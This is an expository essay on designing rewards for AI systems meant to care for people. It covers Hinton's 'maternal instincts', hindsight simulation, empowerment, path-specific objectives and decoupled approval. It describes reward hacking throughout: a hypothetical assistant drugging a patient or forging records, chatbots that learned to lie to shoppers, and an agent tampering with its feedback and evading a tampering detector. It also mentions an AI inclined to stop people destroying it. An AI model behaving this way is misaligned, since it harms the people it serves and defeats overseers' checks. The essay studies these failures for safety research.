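If the AI does acquire the right kind of pride, it will want to behave well and also want people to be happy. Byrnes's pessimist fears that the desire for people's happiness would gradually outweigh the desire to behave well. The AI might shift social norms without ever breaking one, perhaps unintentionally, until forcing bliss on people became socially acceptable.

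The optimist thinks a farsighted AI would notice where its nudges were leading and disapprove. In the optimist's view, human culture drifts because nobody is in charge of it, whereas a single dominant AI could plan. The pessimist objects that the optimist wants the AI's pride not to depend on consequences, so that the AI isn't ruthless, but also to depend on them, so that its norms don't drift.

The optimist then argues that at some intermediate strength, Sympathy Reward should matter without taking over, since a very strong one overwhelms everything else and a very weak one does nothing. The pessimist mostly accepts this argument but says it isn't airtight, and both agree that nobody knows what that strength is.

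The running example shows what the argument leaves out. Multiply the patient's true affect by a strength s, keep the 5 points for attention, and subtract a penalty P for the shame of drugging someone. The three most important scores are then:

- helping: 2 − s
- sitting with the patient and doing nothing: 5 − 10s
- drugging: 4 + 10s − P

Helping beats sitting if s is above one third, and it beats drugging if P is greater than 2 + 11s. When P is 20, any s between about 0.33 and 1.64 makes helping the best action. When P is 5, no value of s does, because any sympathy strong enough to make helping beat sitting also makes drugging beat helping.

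The safe range exists only if the pride is strong enough, and the strength needed depends on what the AI can invent. If it developed a drug ten times as pleasant, with an affect of 100, even a penalty of 20 would leave no safe setting, and P would have to exceed about 36. The slow change in norms that worries the pessimist would instead lower P by making drugging less shameful.

Byrnes thinks the problem is one of balance and could be solved in principle, but he prefers to avoid part of it by asking less of the AI. In his favorite plan, the AI is what he calls a truth-seeking, disagreeable nerd. It studies the dangers of superintelligence and tells people what it finds, leaving them to act on it. He expects even this plan to fail, but thinks the others he knows of are worse.

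### The dilemma of updating

Any such AI has to learn which situations are good and which are bad. Byrnes supposes that some system supplies labels, for example marking an action as honest or dishonest. The AI uses these labels to learn quick, gut-level evaluations, which he calls visceral reactions, and these shape its motivations. The programmers then have to decide whether the AI should keep learning from new labels. Byrnes sees a serious problem either way and calls this the "visceral reaction updating dilemma".

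If the AI keeps learning, it can encounter situations where the labels no longer mean what the programmers intended. Suppose the assistant's labels come from patients' own reports, and a new drug makes patients insist they have never felt better. The assistant then learns from every report that drugged patients are doing well. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once somebody optimizes for it.

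If the learning stops, the reactions stay attached to the ideas the AI had at the time, while its understanding of the world keeps changing. The assistant might have learned to react negatively to a single broad idea of a patient in pain. After years of medical study, it might think in dozens of finer categories and rarely use the old one. It would still have the reaction, but little would trigger it. Byrnes adds that an AI can outgrow its ideas this way even without new technology, just by thinking hard about philosophy.

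The dilemma affects one of Byrnes's own methods for building Sympathy Reward. The reward needs some representation of human emotions inside the AI to respond to. In this method, the AI watches a great deal of video, and programmers then look inside the network for its concepts of joy or pain and label them. Those labels can go out of date like any others.

For a long time Byrnes would reject one plan because of one half of the dilemma, then reject the next because of the other half. He now thinks both problems are unavoidable, since human values face them too, and he leans toward continued updating, which is roughly what people do. His truth-seeking AI would postpone some of the trouble by advising people before it developed new technologies. He also hopes an AI with foresight would protect the values it cares about.

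These replies don't help much in the assistant's case. The drug is already in the cabinet, so there is nothing to postpone. And foresight leads the assistant to protect whatever values it has when it begins to look ahead. If it has already learned from blissful patients that the drug is good for them, it will protect that value too.

### Hinton's maternal instincts

The best-known proposal to build care into AI came from Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks. *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive superintelligent AI* (Egan, 2025) reports that he presented it in August 2025 at Ai4, an industry conference in Las Vegas. Hinton argued that companies will not be able to keep AI systems submissive once the systems are much smarter than people. A baby controlling its mother was the only example he knew of a less intelligent being controlling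 a more intelligent one. He therefore wanted AI systems to have "maternal instincts" that would make them care about people even after surpassing them. He said he did not know how to do this technically.

Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist and longtime friend of his, told CNN that this was the wrong way to frame it. She wants AI that preserves human dignity and agency, and a baby has little agency. Emmett Shear, who runs the AI alignment company Softmax, preferred cooperative relationships between people and AI to instilling values in AI.

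LeCun was more favorable and said Hinton was describing a simplified version of LeCun's own idea. According to TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital for keeping AI under human control*, LeCun would build AI that can only pursue the objectives people give it, within fixed guardrails. The two most important would be submission to humans and empathy, and many simpler ones would cover things like not running people over. But Hinton had just argued that submission won't last, and an empathy term that rewards visible joy would again favor putting people on heroin drips.

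Harrison Dupré (2025), in *The “Godfather of AI” Has a Bizarre Plan to Save Humanity From Evil AI*, questioned the biology behind the analogy. Many mothers feel no immediate bond with their baby, and research finds that the bond often grows over time, so there may be no ready-made instinct to copy. This weakens the analogy but not the goal of building an AI that cares, since a designer could also try to reproduce the learning through which the bond grows. Hinton had mentioned social pressure on mothers as well as instinct.

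Hinton has since proposed, on a slide at a Toronto conference in 2026, that the AI should want people "to be happy and to realize their full but rather limited potential", as BetaKit reports in *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI that it’s our mother* (2026). These two goals can conflict. The drug makes the patient happy but takes away their potential, and the slide doesn't indicate which goal should take priority.

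In October 2026, Hinton explained how the control would work. ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre que cuida de su bebé indefenso?* (2026) reports him saying that a baby's crying can determine what its mother does. A mother might wish she could sleep through the crying, but she would not want to lose the instinct to respond, because she knows the baby would suffer. He argued that an AI able to rewrite its own code should likewise not want to remove its care.

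The cry is a signal, as this report uses the term, and a mother who only wanted it to stop could close the door or sedate the child. Hinton's example works because she also cares how the child is. His proposal does not specify how a reward could distinguish caring about the child from wanting the crying to stop, how far ahead the AI should look, or who decides what is good for the person.

In *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, Csaba Balogh (2026) tries to fill in some of this for a very small artificial world. Balogh first reverses the roles, with the AI as a child that has to learn care before it can provide it. In the main example, people get thirsty and ask for water, which the AI must bring within two steps. The water may be poisoned. The AI can hand it over, replace it with clean water, or carry on with a task that earns it reward.

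Balogh scores each action by its effect on the recipient's future, not by a report. Suppose the water is poisoned and two steps remain. Continuing the task harms nobody immediately, but it leaves too little time to replace the water and deliver it, so its score drops from 1 to 0.2. Only replacing the water keeps the full score. A veto then limits the AI to actions that score at least 0.5, if there are any, however much reward it would get for the others. AIs with this protection caused no avoidable harm in 486 test episodes, which covered this small world and a second one about harmful speech.

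The veto avoids the difficulty with pride in the running example. Balogh proves that a fixed penalty can restrain the AI only if the AI's own rewards have an upper limit and the penalty is large enough, whereas the veto works however large the rewards become. The updating dilemma is also partly resolved, because as the AI's internal concepts change, it accepts new learning only if it can still recover every required judgment about care from the changed concepts.

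That check is possible because 27 kinds of situation cover everything that matters in the water world, so Balogh can list the right judgments in advance. The rules of harm are also fixed in advance, and the AI can observe whether somebody got clean water in time. For a patient with an infection, nobody can list every situation beforehand or calculate how the month will go, so somebody would have to judge the outcome once it was known. Balogh also has no general result on Hinton's other claim, about whether an AI that could remove its care would choose to keep it.

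## Rewarding outcomes judged afterwards: hindsight simulation

Balogh listed the right judgments for his water world in advance. Where nobody can do that, an assessor can wait to see how the patient's month went before issuing the reward.

Developers usually train chatbots on much quicker judgments. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare a model's answers soon after reading them, and training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. The value of advice depends on what happens when somebody follows it, which raters have to guess. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) argues that this guess is a weak point because the AI can influence it. In the paper's method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, raters see a simulated outcome before they judge the answer.

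### Foresight value and hindsight value

The theory behind the method splits time in two. A user first talks to an AI, then stops talking and acts on what they learned. Only the acting phase counts toward the user's utility, which adds up how good each step is by the user's own preferences, with a discount γ for later steps:

U = r_0 + γ·r_1 + γ²·r_2 + … + γ^N·r_N

The foresight value is the expected utility of the user's choice if the world is as the user believes it to be at the end of the conversation, and the hindsight value is its expected utility if the world is as a simulator predicts. In both cases the user acts on their own beliefs, so a misled user still buys the wrong thing.

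One simulated customer needed a television with 8K resolution, and none of the three on sale had it. On the scale that Liang and colleagues use, leaving the shop with nothing is worth 0, buying an unsuitable television is worth -1, and buying the cheapest suitable one is worth 1. An honest chatbot sends the customer away, for a foresight value of 0. Suppose that a dishonest one names a television and convinces the customer, with probability q, that it is the cheapest with 8K. The foresight value of buying it is

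q · 1 + (1 − q) · (−1) = 2q − 1

When q is 0.9, this is 0.8, so the lie earns more than the truth, although the television is still worth -1 to the customer. The hindsight value has the same form, with the simulator's probability in place of q. If the simulator has access to the fact that the television lacks 8K, it assigns a probability of 0 and the lie earns -1, regardless of what else the chatbot tells the customer.

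*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) uses "hindsight" for something that comes much sooner, the user's next message, such as a complaint that the model ignored an instruction to answer only yes or no. The method finds the words the model would have been less likely to write had it known about the complaint, and trains the model to write them less often. This catches ignored instructions but would miss the lie about the television, because a customer who believes the lie has no reason to complain yet.

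### Televisions, restaurants and courses

Liang and colleagues tested their method on advice about what to buy in an online marketplace, where to eat and which online course to take. Each kind of advice has ten categories, such as laptops or Italian restaurants. The chatbot sees three options, each with a price and a list of eight features marked as present, absent or unspecified. The user has one firm requirement but cannot see the features or, in some versions, the prices. After the conversation, the user picks one of the options or none.

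If the chosen option meets the requirement, its utility is the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid. If someone pays $1,000 when a suitable option cost $800, the utility is 0.8.

The chatbots were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, two fairly small language models. A larger one, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, simulated the outcomes and compared pairs of conversations. Each task had 10,000 of these comparisons for training and another 1,000 for validation. The researchers trained the chatbots in two ways. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) fits a reward model to the comparisons and then trains the chatbot to score well under it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the chatbot directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

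The judge receives some facts about the outcome under partial hindsight, such as whether the purchased item meets the requirement, and all of them under oracle hindsight. The following results are for Llama-2-7B in the marketplace, with satisfaction ratings rescaled to run from -1 to 1.

| Training | Feedback | Satisfaction | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | -0.51 |
| DPO | Partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |
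| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | -0.71 |
| PPO | Partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |

With immediate feedback, customers gave nearly perfect ratings but would have done better to leave without buying anything. Their average utility was -0.71, and only an unsuitable purchase counts as negative, so at least 71% of them bought something that failed their requirement. PPO did more damage than DPO, as one would expect if stronger optimization of a flawed reward makes things worse. Hindsight feedback lowered the ratings and raised utility above zero. The pattern was the same for restaurants and courses.

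The honesty also carried over to other tasks, although Llama-3-8B had trained only on shopping. Its average score on the hallucination tests of TrustLLM, a benchmark of trustworthiness, was 0.44 before training, 0.43 after training with immediate feedback and 0.50 after hindsight training.

### Two hundred human shoppers

A language model played the customer in all of these runs, so Liang and colleagues also recruited 200 people online. Half talked to a Llama-3-8B chatbot trained on immediate feedback and half to one trained with partial hindsight. Participants rated the chatbot after deciding what to buy. Buyers then learned whether their item met the requirement, everyone rated the chatbot again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the item.

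| Measure | Immediate feedback | Partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | -0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost identical, so a company that asked customers how they liked the chat would have found no reason to prefer either chatbot. The difference appeared only after people found out what they had bought. First ratings correlated with utility only among users of the hindsight-trained chatbot.

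The participants were following assigned requirements in ten scenarios and spent no money of their own, so the study is weak evidence of how people feel after a bad purchase in real life. It does show that real people believe the same false claims as the simulated customer. In a separate check with ten scenarios and 30 people for each, the language model's preferred store matched the human majority's in all ten.

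With partial hindsight, though, people see only the outcome of their own choice, so they can recognize a false promise about it but cannot tell that they missed a better option. Liang and colleagues give the example of a customer who needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks at the lowest price. Two models had them, at $950 and $770, but the hindsight-trained chatbot said only the $950 model qualified. The racks did adjust, so the customer had nothing to complain about, although the utility was only 0.81.

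### When a wrong simulator is good enough

Liang and colleagues claim that the method tolerates the mistakes a simulator will make, as long as they do not depend on what the AI told the user. The designers therefore leave the conversation out of the simulator's prompt and give it the user's decision, from which it predicts the consequences. If a chatbot convinces a customer that a television has 8K, that claim never reaches the simulator and so cannot mislead it.

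When the chatbot's own weaker model, Llama-2-7B, replaced the 70-billion-parameter simulator, utility with PPO fell from 0.18 to 0.12, still far above the -0.71 from immediate feedback.

Independence removes the incentive to create errors in the simulator, but not the incentive to find existing ones. For example, if the simulator wrongly treated a certain brand as always having 8K, the chatbot could earn reward by recommending that brand, and every customer who followed the recommendation would be disappointed.

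The same could happen to the patient with the infection. With an accurate simulator, drugging the patient scores 7 points less than helping, so drugging would score higher only if the simulator overrated the patient's condition after the drug by more than 7 points. Suppose the simulator's errors for different drugs are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 2 points. An error that large occurs for about one drug in 4,300. An assistant that considered a single drug would almost never find one that scored higher than helping, but an assistant that searched through 10,000 similar drugs would have a 90% chance of finding at least one. The chatbots in the experiments searched much less than that, partly because this kind of training penalizes a model for moving far from its original behavior.

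The independence can also fail. A simulator that learns from medical records will also learn from whatever the assistant writes in them. If the simulator and the assistant are the same network and training keeps updating it in both roles, the easiest way to raise the reward may be to make the simulator more optimistic. The person or model that gives the final verdict has also read the conversation, so the assistant's words may influence the judgment even when the simulator has described the outcome correctly.

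### From a television to a month of illness

A buyer quickly finds out whether a television has 8K, but how well a person's life goes is harder to judge, and much of that life happens later.

Liang and colleagues prove that the error from looking only N steps ahead shrinks exponentially as N grows. The error is at most γ^(N+1) times the largest possible difference in utility between two AI systems, where γ is the discount factor per step. If the patient's later days count 1% less for each day of delay (γ = 0.99), looking a month ahead could still miss up to 73% of that difference, and looking a year ahead could miss up to 2.5%. These are worst cases, but harms such as addiction tend to appear late.

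Simulation saves the assessor from waiting. It also partly solves the earlier problem of training a predictor of the patient's condition, because months of records from other patients can supply examples. Those records cannot supply examples of a new drug or a new kind of persuasion, and a capable optimizer may find one.

*Beyond Reactive Safety* (2025) extends simulation to the indirect effects of advice on society. It uses projections of long-term consequences to improve a model's answers or retrain the model, and reports substantially better alignment. But projections about society are much harder to check than a product's features.

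Outcomes also depend on more than what the assistant does. Some infections clear up by themselves, and good treatment sometimes fails. This luck averages out over many patients, but an assistant that can choose its patients would choose healthy ones. If a cheerful neighbor's condition is +5 without any help, the assistant scores 5 for visiting the neighbor and doing nothing, but -4 for treating the patient.

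Designers could instead reward the difference the assistant makes, by subtracting the condition expected if it did nothing. Treating the patient would then score −1 − (−10) − 3, or 6, and sitting with the neighbor would score 0. Tong and colleagues gave their vat-smashing agent a bonus based on the same principle.

This correction gives the assistant a reason to make itself indispensable. Once the patient depends on it for every meal, the patient would go hungry if it did nothing, so each meal earns a large reward. Avoiding this would require comparing the outcome with a life in which the assistant had never arrived. Nobody can observe that life, so the correction would depend entirely on the simulator.

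### How the person feels, and what they say later

An assessor also has to decide what to measure, and felt affect is one candidate. If the assessor averages it over the month, looking away scores -10, hushing -11 and helping -4. A drug that lasts all month scores highest, at 9, as it also did under the belief reward, so waiting to judge does not correct this problem.

Basing the reward on the person's own later judgment can remove the incentive to take that shortcut. A patient who has come off the drug and learned about the infection would probably be furious. This measure also respects the patient most, because it lets them decide what mattered.

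But some patients never give a judgment. If a missing judgment counted as neutral, letting the patient die would score 0, which is higher than the score for helping. The shopping experiments also gave a 0 when customers bought nothing, but this was harmless because those customers learned nothing new. When a patient dies, the assessor would have to score the death directly.

The patients who do answer may have changed during the month. People get used to many things, and some come to approve of what others did to them. An assistant could keep a patient indoors and spend the month persuading them that they never much liked going out. At the end, the patient might sincerely say that life is fine, without anyone having forged a record.

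Liang and colleagues did not face this problem, because their chatbot stops talking before the customer acts and their formula keeps the customer's preferences fixed. A household assistant keeps talking to the patient all month. With each extra week, the patient learns more about how things turned out, but the assistant also has more time to shape what the patient thinks of it.

One remedy is to show the patient a simulated month before the assistant acts and ask how they would rate it by their present standards. The assistant's later persuasion could not affect that judgment, but the patient could also veto changes they would later be right to welcome. Somebody who drinks heavily may find a simulated year without alcohol bleak, then be grateful for it once they have lived it. Neither the earlier nor the later judgment is always right, and I know of no rule for choosing between them. A person's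 friends often disagree about such cases too.

### How many choices the person has

The third candidate avoids asking people what they want. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques rewarded one agent for giving another more choices in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (2021). Most goals are easier to reach from a position with many options, so a helper that adds options should usually be useful even if it doesn't know the goal.

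They define choice in three ways. Discrete choice counts the situations that the other agent, the leader, can reach within n steps. Entropic choice measures how varied the leader's situation is likely to be after n steps. Immediate choice measures only how unpredictable the leader's next action is, which is much easier to compute.

In a small grid world, the leader could get an apple only if the helper stood on a switch that held a door open. The helper did so when it looked far enough ahead and gave enough weight to the future. In a harder game, two agents had to stand on different sides of an apple to collect it. A helper rewarded for the leader's immediate choice did about as well as one that shared the leader's reward. In a game of tag, three helpers rewarded for the leader's choice protected it from pursuers better than helpers that shared the leader's reward, possibly because choice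 changes at every moment while captures are rare.

The method failed when the apple lay at the end of a dead-end corridor, even though the leader could reach it alone. Because a corridor offers few choices, helpers that looked only one step ahead but valued the future highly stood in the entrance and kept the leader out. A hospital bed also offers few choices, so an assistant with too short a horizon might keep the patient at home, where there is more to do this week, and let the infection spread.

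Another weakness of immediate choice is that it falls when someone consistently prefers one action, even if others remain open. Someone who is equally likely to take either of two actions has 1 bit of immediate choice, while someone who takes one of them 99% of the time has only 0.08 bits. A confused patient would therefore score higher than one who knows what they want. The leader's behavior was fixed in these experiments, so the helpers could not raise its score by confusing it.

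A related measure is empowerment, which is how much a person's actions affect what happens next. A person locked in a room with a key has more empowerment than one locked in without a key, even if the key is never used. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the idea to writing code. The assistant fills in the longest stretch of text to which a language model assigns a high enough probability, and the programmer makes the design decisions. This works better for code, where the predictable parts are mostly tedious, than for illness, where people may want help with the hardest decision.

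#### Other people's choices

Giving one person more choices can leave someone else with fewer. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) placed a user, a bystander and an assistant in small grids with walls and movable boxes. They trained the assistant to maximize the user's empowerment, then compared the bystander's empowerment with its level when the assistant acted at random.

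Across four sets of 100 layouts, the bystander lost empowerment in 27% to 56% of layouts. Some assistants stopped on the bystander's goal. Others left the bystander trapped in a corner because the user never needed to go there. An assistant that tried to infer the user's goal did worse when it could also freeze the bystander, reducing the bystander's empowerment in 96% of layouts.

Adding the bystander's empowerment to the reward increased that empowerment in 52% of the 106 layouts where an assistant serving only the user had harmed the bystander, with no significant change in the rest. But the user reached fewer goals. If the patient's wife also lives in the house, somebody has to decide how much her choices count.

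Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose an answer. They object that empowerment, as an information measure, has no clear connection to whether people can get what they want. Their measure starts from the chance C that a person attains a given goal, discounted for delay, if they pursue it in a realistic way with realistic mistakes. A person's power, in bits, is

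power = log₂ Σ C²

where the sum runs over all the goals the person might have. The square favors reliability. Someone who can attain either of two goals for certain has 1 bit, and someone with a 50% chance at each of four goals has 0 bits. Because people make more mistakes when they have too many options, the measure also stops an assistant from burying them in choices.

When Heitzig and Potham combine people's power, they give much more weight to those who have little. With their formula's inequality aversion set to 1, no gain to one other person who also started with a single bit of power can justify taking away someone's last bit. This would protect the wife fairly well.

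If the reward measures a patient's choice, the assistant gains little by drugging the patient into a stupor, provided the model of human behavior correctly predicts that someone in that state attains very little. Hushing the patient or looking away also gains it little, since an untreated infection soon limits what a person can do. But as with Tong and colleagues' measure, the assistant would have little reason to treat pain that leaves people able to pursue their goals.

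The measure also creates new shortcuts. Heitzig and Potham calculate that their AI would usually let people pause it but would probably stop them from destroying it, because destroying it would permanently end its help. It might also give people false beliefs about one another if this helped them coordinate. Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce convenient but inaccurate models of the world, which they call "wishful thinking". Their results so far are proofs and small worked examples, with no trained system. To reduce dependence on the AI, they suggest making it plan as if it might break down at any time, which would give it a reason to teach the patient to manage alone.

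### When the assessor can be misled

Suppose that the designers solve all of this, and the assessor judges the patient's condition correctly whenever the evidence is honest. The assistant's reward is the verdict minus the cost:

| Action | Assessor's verdict | Cost | Verdict reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help | -1 | 3 | -4 |
| Look away | -10 | 0 | -10 |
| Hush the person | -10 | 1 | -11 |
| Drug them | -10 | 1 | -11 |
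| Mislead the assessor | 0 | 2 | -2 |

Helping scores 6 points higher than looking away and 7 points higher than drugging the patient. No earlier reward that designers could compute ranked helping above all three ways of interfering with the patient or the camera. But falsifying the record, which scored lowest under the original distress reward, now scores highest, by 2 points.

Audits could change which action scores higher. If an audit exposes the false record with probability p and the assessor then gives the true verdict of −10, misleading scores −2 − 10p on average, so helping scores higher once audits catch more than one false record in five. A bolder assistant would claim that the patient is thriving. If that claim earned a verdict of +10 when undetected, audits would have to catch more than three in five for helping to score higher.

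These figures assume that the assistant cannot tell which records the auditors will check. With audits alone, an assistant that could predict them would treat the patients whose records were due to be checked and forge the other records. Causal methods instead try to remove the gain from influencing the assessor, whether or not anyone is checking.

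## Removing the gain from influencing people's signals: path-specific objectives

In the last table, falsifying the record came out ahead because it raised the verdict by 10 points and lost only 2. Designers can subtract a penalty whenever the assistant influences the patient's signals or the assessor, but the penalty has to outweigh the gain from every kind of influence the assistant can find. Alternatively, they can calculate the reward so that this influence never enters it, in which case forging a record loses 2 points and gains nothing.

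### Penalizing changes in what people want

Recommender systems, which choose the videos or articles people see, provide a detailed example of a penalty. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) point out in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that some tastes are easier to satisfy than others. A recommender trained to maximize long-term engagement therefore gains by moving people toward the easier ones.

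To measure such shifts, Carroll and colleagues train a neural network on records of what users saw and chose. The network predicts how users' preferences would develop under a recommender that nobody has deployed yet. The researchers then pick some "safe shifts" that they trust not to do much harm and treat anything far from these as suspect, without trying to define which changes are good. One safe shift is no change from the user's initial preferences. Another is the "natural" shift, which is how preferences would develop if the recommender chose items at random.

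The distance from a safe shift is the extra value users get from the chosen items because their preferences have moved:

distance = Σ (value by the user's actual preferences − value by the safe preferences)

The penalized recommender maximizes value minus a weighted sum of the two distances. With Carroll and colleagues' weights, this amounts to counting the user's current, initial and natural preferences equally when valuing each item. The table shows the total value of what simulated users chose, judged separately by each of these three kinds of preferences.

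| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | -0.08 | -1.09 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender without a penalty scored highest when judged by the preferences it had produced, but judged by their original preferences, users would have been slightly better off with no recommender. Adding the penalty reduced value, as judged by users' current preferences, by about 30% and prevented most of the preference shift. Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation so that changing people's tastes would increase the recommender's reward, so it doesn't show how strong this incentive is in real recommenders. They also accept that the penalty will apply to some harmless changes, since no list of safe shifts is complete.

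Penalizing harmless changes is a serious problem when a patient is in pain, because relief also changes the signal. Suppose the assistant's reward is the patient's signal minus the cost, and the designers also subtract λ for each point by which the signal differs from -10, its value if the assistant does nothing.

| Action | Signal minus cost | Change in signal | Penalized reward |
|---|---|---|---|
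| Help | -4 | 9 | -4 − 9λ |
| Look away | -10 | 0 | -10 |
| Hush the person | -1 | 10 | -1 − 10λ |
| Drug them | 9 | 20 | 9 − 20λ |
| Mislead the assessor | -12 | 0 | -12 |

Drugging scores highest until λ reaches 0.95, and above that looking away does. Helping never scores highest, because any penalty large enough to deter drugging also penalizes relief enough to put helping below looking away.

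The penalized assistant's reward still depends on the signal. If λ is above 1, the reward is highest when the signal stays at -10. If the designers measured change from the patient's initial signal, as with Carroll's initial preferences, a visiting doctor who eased the pain would lower the assistant's reward, and the assistant would have a reason to keep the doctor out.

### Which variables an agent has a reason to control

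Removing the gain requires knowing how the agent's action affects its reward, which causal influence diagrams show. They have one node for the agent's decision, one or more for its utility (the quantity it maximizes), and others for facts about the world. An arrow from one node to another means the first directly affects the second.

Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, give the example of a lecturer who decides whether to put a lecture online and wants the students to do well on a test. The decision affects attendance, which affects test results. Illness also affects attendance, but the lecturer cannot influence who gets ill. The lecturer also knows the reviews of a recent paper, but the decision cannot change them and they do not affect the test.

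The lecturer has a control incentive over attendance, because changing it is a means to better results. To define this exactly, Carey and colleagues start from the best available policy. They then ask whether utility would differ if one variable, X, took the value it would have had under some other decision, d, while the actual decision stayed the same:

E[U with X as under d] ≠ E[U]

The agent has a control incentive over X if this holds for some d in a situation that can occur, no matter which optimal policy the agent follows. An older definition required only that the agent would gain if it could set X at will. By that definition, a chess program always has an incentive to make its opponent resign at once, although no move can achieve that.

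Under the new definition, a control incentive over X is possible only if the diagram has a chain of arrows from the decision through X to the utility. There is such a chain through attendance, but not through illness or the paper reviews.

For the patient, the legitimate chain runs from treatment to their condition, then to what they feel and show, and then to the verdict. Hushing the patient adds an arrow directly from the action to the signal, a drug adds one to what they feel, and forgery adds one to the assessor's evidence. If the reward depends on the verdict, the assistant may have a control incentive over every variable along these routes.

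### Delicate state and the default action

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose removing selected arrows from the calculation of the reward while leaving the world as it is. They first separate out the "delicate" parts of the world, which are hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate.

A person's political views, for example, are delicate because there may be no ethically acceptable way to rank them, and a recommender that gained from changing them could do so. The device that issues the reward is delicate because an agent that has altered it can no longer be punished through it. A market price may be delicate because the law forbids traders to move it deliberately.

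The designers next choose a default action, such as what a trusted policy would do, and predict how the delicate state would develop if the agent took it. They then score each possible action as if the delicate state had followed that prediction, while everything else responds to the action itself:

score of action a = expected utility, given a, with the delicate state as under the default

This is a path-specific objective because it counts an action's effects along some causal paths and ignores the rest. The agent cannot raise its score through the delicate state, since the predicted value is the same whatever the agent does. It therefore has no control incentive there, according to the test on the diagram.

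Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with a robot whose goal is to reach an ice cream before it melts. It can take a long route or a short one along a river, but a person is standing on the short route, and the robot can barge them into the water. In this example, the delicate state is the person's position.

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long way | Reward 1, episode ends | Reward 1, episode ends |
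| Take the short way | Nothing happens | Reward 10, episode ends |
| Barge | Person falls in the river, reward 0 | Nothing happens |

An ordinary agent barges, takes the short way and gets a reward of 10. The path-specific agent scores its plans as if the person stayed on the path. In that calculation, the short way remains blocked even if the agent barges, so it takes the long way for a reward of 1.

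A penalty of 11 for barging would also work here, since it would reduce the ordinary agent's total to -1. But this example has only one harmful action, and the designers know what it is. The path-specific objective doesn't need a list of ways to move the person, though it does need a sensible default position for them. If the calculation put the person in the river from the start, the short way would appear to be worth 10, and the agent would keep trying it even when someone was standing there.

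The agent still responds to what actually happens. In another version, it takes a random action 10% of the time and occasionally knocks the person into the river by accident. When that happens, it takes the short way, which raises its average reward to 1.43.

Farquhar and colleagues regard this as useful flexibility, and for many delicate states it is. As a model of compassion it is disturbing, because an agent that gains nothing from changing somebody's state gains nothing from improving it. The robot goes to get ice cream while a person is in the river. It had no reason to push the person in, but it would also have no reason to pull them out.

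### A recommender with no reason to change tastes

Farquhar and colleagues also tested the method on recommenders in a simulation from Krueger, Maharaj and Leike's *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020). The simulation has ten types of user and ten types of article. Users who click become more likely to return, and every user becomes more interested in the topics they are shown. At regular intervals, the training procedure replaces the worst recommenders with copies of the best. This selection favors recommenders that make their users more predictable, even if each one only learns to predict the next click.

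The researchers treated users' preferences as delicate but not their loyalty, since earning loyalty through good recommendations seems acceptable. They chose which recommenders to copy by scoring each one as if users' preferences had followed a default. They tried three defaults: users' initial preferences, preferences simulated under random recommendations, and preferences given by a simple rule that slowly strengthens each user's liking for their favorite topic.

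With all three defaults, preferences drifted less than under ordinary training. Accuracy fell only slightly, loyalty changed at about the same rate, and training took less than 15% longer. The random-recommendation default did slightly better than the other two.

But preferences still drifted a good deal, even though the method removed an incentive to change them. A recommender that predicts well tends to show people the same topic repeatedly, and in this simulation people come to like whatever they see. Even random recommendations caused some drift.

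### Rating a different action from the one taken

An earlier method, decoupled approval, applies the same principle to the mechanism that delivers feedback. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), the agent draws two actions independently from its current policy at each step. It carries out one and asks a supervisor about the other. The supervisor's rating changes only how likely the agent is to choose the action it asked about.

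Suppose the assistant can either help, which deserves a score of -4, or forge the record, which deserves -12. Forging also adds 10 to the next score, so in ordinary training it gets -2 and beats helping. Under decoupled approval, the extra 10 points go to whichever action the assistant happened to ask about. If it forges half the time, both actions receive an average bonus of 5, so helping gets 1 and forging gets -7. Helping stays 8 points ahead at any rate of forging, and policy-gradient training responds on average only to the difference between the scores.

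Farquhar and colleagues classify this as a special case of their framework. In this case, the feedback mechanism is the delicate state, and the default is another sample from the agent's own policy.

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks stores the agent's feedback, so the agent can change the feedback by pushing a block. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the observed feedback differed from the true feedback by more than 10 at any point. They measured return as the true value of the apples collected.

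| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Feedback the agent cannot change | 6% | 14.8 |

These results let us directly compare penalizing influence with removing the gain from it. The penalty relied on a neural network trained to detect tampering. This detector caught every episode with tampering by an ordinary agent it had not seen before. But an agent trained against the detector learned to move each block a little at a time, and it tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

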